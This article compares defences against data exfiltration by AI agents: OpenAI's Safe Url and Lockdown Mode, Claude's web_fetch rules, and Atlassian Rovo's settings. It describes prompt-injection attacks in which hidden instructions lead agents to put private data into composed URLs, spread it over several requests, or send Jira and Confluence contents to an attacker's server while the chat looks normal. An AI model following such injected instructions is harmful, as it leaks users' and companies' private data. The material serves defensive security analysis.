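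PixelLeak also differs from an induced leak such as Cursor's, where the image's address contains the data. In PixelLeak, the agent had already uploaded the data and the address only gave reviewers the location, so loading the picture revealed nothing new. Blocking automatic requests would have hidden the screenshots from the reviewers but left them open to everyone else.

Most defences against induced leaks would not have helped here either. A filter for malicious instructions would have found none, and an allowlist would almost certainly have included GitHub, since the agents needed it for their work. Willison's trifecta does not describe the situation, because the agents needed only access to private data and a way to publish it, and never had to read anything from a stranger.

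An induced leak usually sends a limited amount of text to one person who wants it and knows how to use it. An accidental upload to a public repository can expose whole screens and recordings to everybody until someone deletes them, but a stranger still has to find them. The induced leak is clearly worse for an access key, though the accidental upload might be worse for plans or customer records that stay public for months.

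The most direct protection against such accidents is to require a person's approval before an agent creates a public repository or uploads anything to one. This is less tiresome than approving web pages, because developers rarely need a new public repository. Agents also need a private way to show pictures to reviewers. Pipeline Mag, whose article is AI-generated, reports that GitHub's command-line program can now attach images, but that companies still have to find and change the skills in which agents have already saved the old method.

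The images are also hard to find. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checks only its official GitHub account would miss them. The usual scanning tools look for passwords in text but not in images. Glow, which began contacting affected organisations on 9 September, advises companies to start their search with the people who contribute to their private projects, including those who have left, and to replace any credentials readable in a screenshot.

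## Can a rule about web addresses tell a safe request from a leak?

Software can rarely tell from an address whether the text in it is private. An access key, for example, looks much like the codes that ordinary websites put in their links. So before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether somebody had already published it.

OpenAI explained the safeguard in its post about agents that click links, published on 28 January 2026 with a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. OpenAI calls the system Safe Url in a March 2026 post, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*.

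### How OpenAI checks an address

1. A crawler, which is a program that follows links across the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address by itself, for example to read an article or show an image, OpenAI looks for exactly that address in the crawler's records.
3. If the records contain it, ChatGPT fetches it.
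4. If they don't, ChatGPT either tries a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that it may include information from the conversation. The user can then open the link, copy it or leave it alone.

The crawler recorded its addresses without seeing the conversation, so none of them can contain text taken from it. If an attacker gets ChatGPT to add a user's phone number to the address of the attacker's server, almost certainly nobody has ever published the resulting address, so it fails the check. OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data.

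The argument depends on keeping the crawler separate from the chats. If OpenAI also recorded addresses that users pasted into ChatGPT, one person's private link could count as public in another person's conversation. The match also has to cover the whole address, because an attacker's site may have ordinary public pages.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites and rejected it as incomplete. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end somewhere else. People also visit far more sites than a list could reasonably hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless links. OpenAI feared that users would learn to click through these warnings without thinking.

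The Bing leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot support OpenAI's choice. A check for the exact address would have found no match, because each address contained the victim's data.

OpenAI's rule is also stricter than the Safe Browsing check that Google applies to links in Gemini. An attacker's new domain may pass Google's check, but OpenAI treats any previously unseen address as unverified.

OpenAI's rule is less convenient for pages that a website creates on request. A search for hotels on particular dates probably produces an address the crawler has never recorded, even though the user wants ChatGPT to open it. Some website owners also ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

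### What the choice of a public address can disclose

The rule keeps the user's text out of the address, but it does not hide which address ChatGPT opens. In OpenAI's car-search example, the page for London is public. If the crawler has recorded it along with pages for other cities, ChatGPT can open it without a warning. The site's operator then learns that somebody using ChatGPT to look for a car is interested in London.

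An attacker could exploit such choices. According to Embrace The Red, where Johann Rehberger had described the same weakness in 2023, OpenAI's paper acknowledges this. Browsers already make the attack harder because they may reuse a stored copy instead of requesting an address again, and because requests can arrive out of order.

A check on one address at a time may also miss a leak spread over several requests. Lan and colleagues tested this on their own agent and found that spreading the data out made the leak less reliable but could get it past simple checks. To catch such leaks, a vendor has to look at an agent's requests together.

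The remaining leak is probably too slow and unreliable to be much use for extracting long documents. It matters more when the secret is short. For example, a single yes or no could reveal whether a company plans to close a factory, and that information could be worth a lot.

### Does ChatGPT leak less in practice?

OpenAI assumes that attackers will sometimes succeed in manipulating ChatGPT. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email posing as a message about a company restructuring worked in half of the tests. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to cooperate, and that Safe Url is meant to stop the rest.

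*The Framing Gap*, an independent study from August 2026, gives some support to this account. It compared the ChatGPT product with a model that developers access directly through OpenAI's programming interface. The model leaked a secret in up to 100% of trials, depending on the attack, while ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials.

The researchers could not see inside ChatGPT, so they did not say which safeguard was responsible. The sample was also small. If ChatGPT leaked in 6% of such attacks, 48 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of producing no leak. The result suggests that the finished product is much safer than the bare model, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the address check.

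The same researchers showed why relying on instructions to the model is risky. A rule against revealing the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but the rate was 48.8% with a rule that listed particular behaviours and omitted those three words. A developer could easily write the second rule and believe it was stricter. An address check doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

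They also found that a separate detector recognised every version of their attack and raised no false alarms. OpenAI is more sceptical of such detectors, arguing that spotting a well-developed attack is as hard as spotting a lie and that the detector often lacks the necessary context. Both may be right, since the only attacks tested were the researchers' own.

Safe Url also covers only some features. It applies to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that writes long reports. Small programs in Canvas and ChatGPT Apps run in a sandbox, which should detect unexpected connections and ask the user for consent. Each new feature needs one of these protections.

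### Which addresses can Claude open?

Anthropic limits which addresses Claude can open with web_fetch, a tool for reading web pages and PDF files, without using a crawler's records. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct addresses, and the tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results. Addresses from programs that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers do not count, presumably because Claude could write a program to compose one.

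The tool also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, a small fraction of the 8,000 bytes that web software should accept. A single request therefore can't carry much text, but most access keys would fit. Developers can limit the number of requests, which is unlimited by default, or restrict the tool to certain domains.

Willison liked this approach when Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, but he noticed that the rule allows any address in a user's message. In many applications, the developer's software puts a stranger's email or document into that message, so any address in the stranger's text passes the check. He still thought the ban on composed addresses gave the most protection, because the usual attack depends on the agent adding private data to an address.

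The rule had a gap because, until July 2026, web_fetch could also open links on pages it had already fetched. This let Claude move around a website much as a person does, but the site's owner chooses the links. The developer Ayush Paul showed in *The Memory Heist* (2026) that a hostile site could use this to get personal details out of Claude.

Paul tested the Claude app on his own account, without any experimental settings. Claude adds a summary of a user's recent conversations to each new one and can also search older ones. Paul's full name, employer and home town reached his test server, while the chat looked harmless. He points out that a chatbot's memory may also contain work secrets and details about people's relationships.

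Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. Anthropic has since stopped web_fetch from opening links that appear only in pages the tool has fetched. This makes Claude somewhat less useful for exploring a website, because each address must now come from a search result or a message from the user.

The table compares the rules for addresses from different places.

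| Where the address comes from | ChatGPT | Claude's web_fetch |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Opens it | Opens it |
| A public page that the vendor's crawler or search tool has found | Opens it if the crawler recorded exactly that address | Opens it if a search in the conversation returned it |
| A link on a page the agent has just read | Opens it if the crawler recorded exactly that address | Refuses, since July 2026 |
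| The model composed it | Avoids it or asks the user | Refuses |

ChatGPT's rule is more flexible because the user can approve an exception. Claude's is easier for another company to copy because it doesn't require a record of the public web. Anthropic warns developers that some risk remains and advises them to use web_fetch only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

### Asking the user

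A confirmation prompt lets an agent open an address that no rule could approve in advance. But users often approve a whole tool instead of a single request. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) explains that a user who allows "web search" usually can't see the individual addresses the agent will contact. Even detailed logs may shorten them. Such approval does almost nothing to prevent this kind of leak, because the private data is in the part of the address that the user doesn't see.

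OpenAI's warning is better in this respect because it appears for a single address and shows that address. Like the prompts in code editors, it helps only if the user can recognise the private data in it.

OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites partly because it would cause too many warnings, but its own rule has a similar problem with sites that block cataloguing. The owners may not know their sites do this. Claude's first request to Paul's test site failed because Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, had added a file with instructions for robots without asking him.

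### Limiting the network

A company can also restrict network access for the whole environment an agent works in. The restriction then covers programs the agent writes and tools it installs, as well as its browsing tool. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a developer can turn internet access on or off, list the permitted domains and limit the types of request. The settings screen labels internet access "Elevated Risk", and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the label will stay until better safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

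These limits work well for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that maintains one program may need only the company's code storage and a few sites that host software libraries. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* calls domain lists impractical for agents that gather information from many sources, since nobody can predict which sites they will need.

Even a short list of allowed domains can let data leak. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, could contact only certain domains, but one of them belonged to Anthropic's service for developers, where customers can store files. In January 2026, Willison described PromptArmor's finding that an attacker with an account on that service could receive files from the victim's computer. Van Acker and colleagues described the same weakness in website policies.

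Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. Salesforce left a domain on its list of permitted image sources after its registration had expired, and researchers registered the domain themselves.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users who don't want to rely on these judgements can turn on Lockdown Mode, which disables or limits many features that connect to the internet. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and on 4 June began offering it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Articles disagree about when it began, and The Hacker News gives only the June date.

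OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the effects:

| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Programs in Canvas | Users can't give them access to the network |
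| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them, but can work with files the user uploads |
| Connected apps in personal accounts | ChatGPT loses live access and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Codex | No change to network access |

Using stored pages deals with the weakness that remains in Safe Url. When ChatGPT reads a copy on OpenAI's own network, the site's owner receives no request and can't learn anything from the choice of page. But this means giving up live browsing. A journalist with confidential documents might be glad to do that, while someone who mainly uses ChatGPT to follow the news or compare prices would find it much less useful.

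OpenAI originally said the mode suited a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that losing features was worthwhile for people at higher risk.

Willison (2026) thought the design looked very good because it uses fixed rules to stop data from leaving, rather than asking an AI model to decide which requests are safe. But he also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's normal settings must offer weaker protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that Safe Url leaves a small leak, which supports his conclusion.

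The mode has had gaps, such as the page-preview flaw Check Point found. Users can switch it off for a single chat, and may be most tempted to when they need live web pages for work that also involves private files. Even with the mode on, hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT through an uploaded file or a stored page and make its answer wrong. OpenAI says it can't guarantee that the mode will prevent every leak.

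Connected apps need the most care in a managed workspace. OpenAI advises administrators not to let members in Lockdown Mode use untrusted apps. It also advises against letting ChatGPT make changes through a trusted app if outsiders might see the result. For example, an agent that can comment on a public web page can leak information without fetching an address.

### Does switching off web search stop the requests?

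The name of a setting can mislead administrators about what it blocks. Atlassian's AI agent, Rovo, works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its shared document tool, Confluence. Administrators can turn off web search in Rovo for their whole organisation, and many would reasonably expect this to stop Rovo from contacting outside websites.

Disabling Rovo's search tool did not stop it from leaking data, according to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026. The setting left on the tool that opens search results, which accepted any address, including one Rovo had just composed. Neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's would have allowed Rovo to open an address it had composed.

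In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent the contents of tickets and Confluence documents to the testers' server without asking for approval. Afterwards, the chat showed only the suggested changes to the tickets. PromptArmor says Rovo also displayed Markdown images, which could be another way to leak data.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the company and opened a case, but sent no further reply for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

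In the same month, another security company, Varonis, disclosed a separate flaw called RovoBlast, which Atlassian did fix. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a single click on a link could put an attacker's instructions into a Rovo chat. Rovo's research agent, which can visit websites over many steps, then sent the data out. In the company's records, this looked much like normal research. An administrator who read only that Atlassian had fixed RovoBlast might wrongly assume that the fix also covered PromptArmor's finding.

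Turning off web search is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't send requests. The product may treat searching, opening a page, displaying an image and running a research agent as separate features, even if they all seem like "the web" to an administrator. Lockdown Mode has a comparable exception for Codex, but OpenAI states it on the help page. Atlassian could avoid the confusion by offering one setting that blocks all outside requests, or by listing the features each setting controls.

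Until vendors offer this, administrators have to test every feature separately. They also can't remove Rovo completely from an Atlassian system. Varonis recommends turning off browsing agents where nobody depends on them and disconnecting services that Rovo doesn't need. It also recommends blocking Rovo's access to legal, personnel and financial files, which limits the damage if an administrator overlooks a feature that can still send requests.
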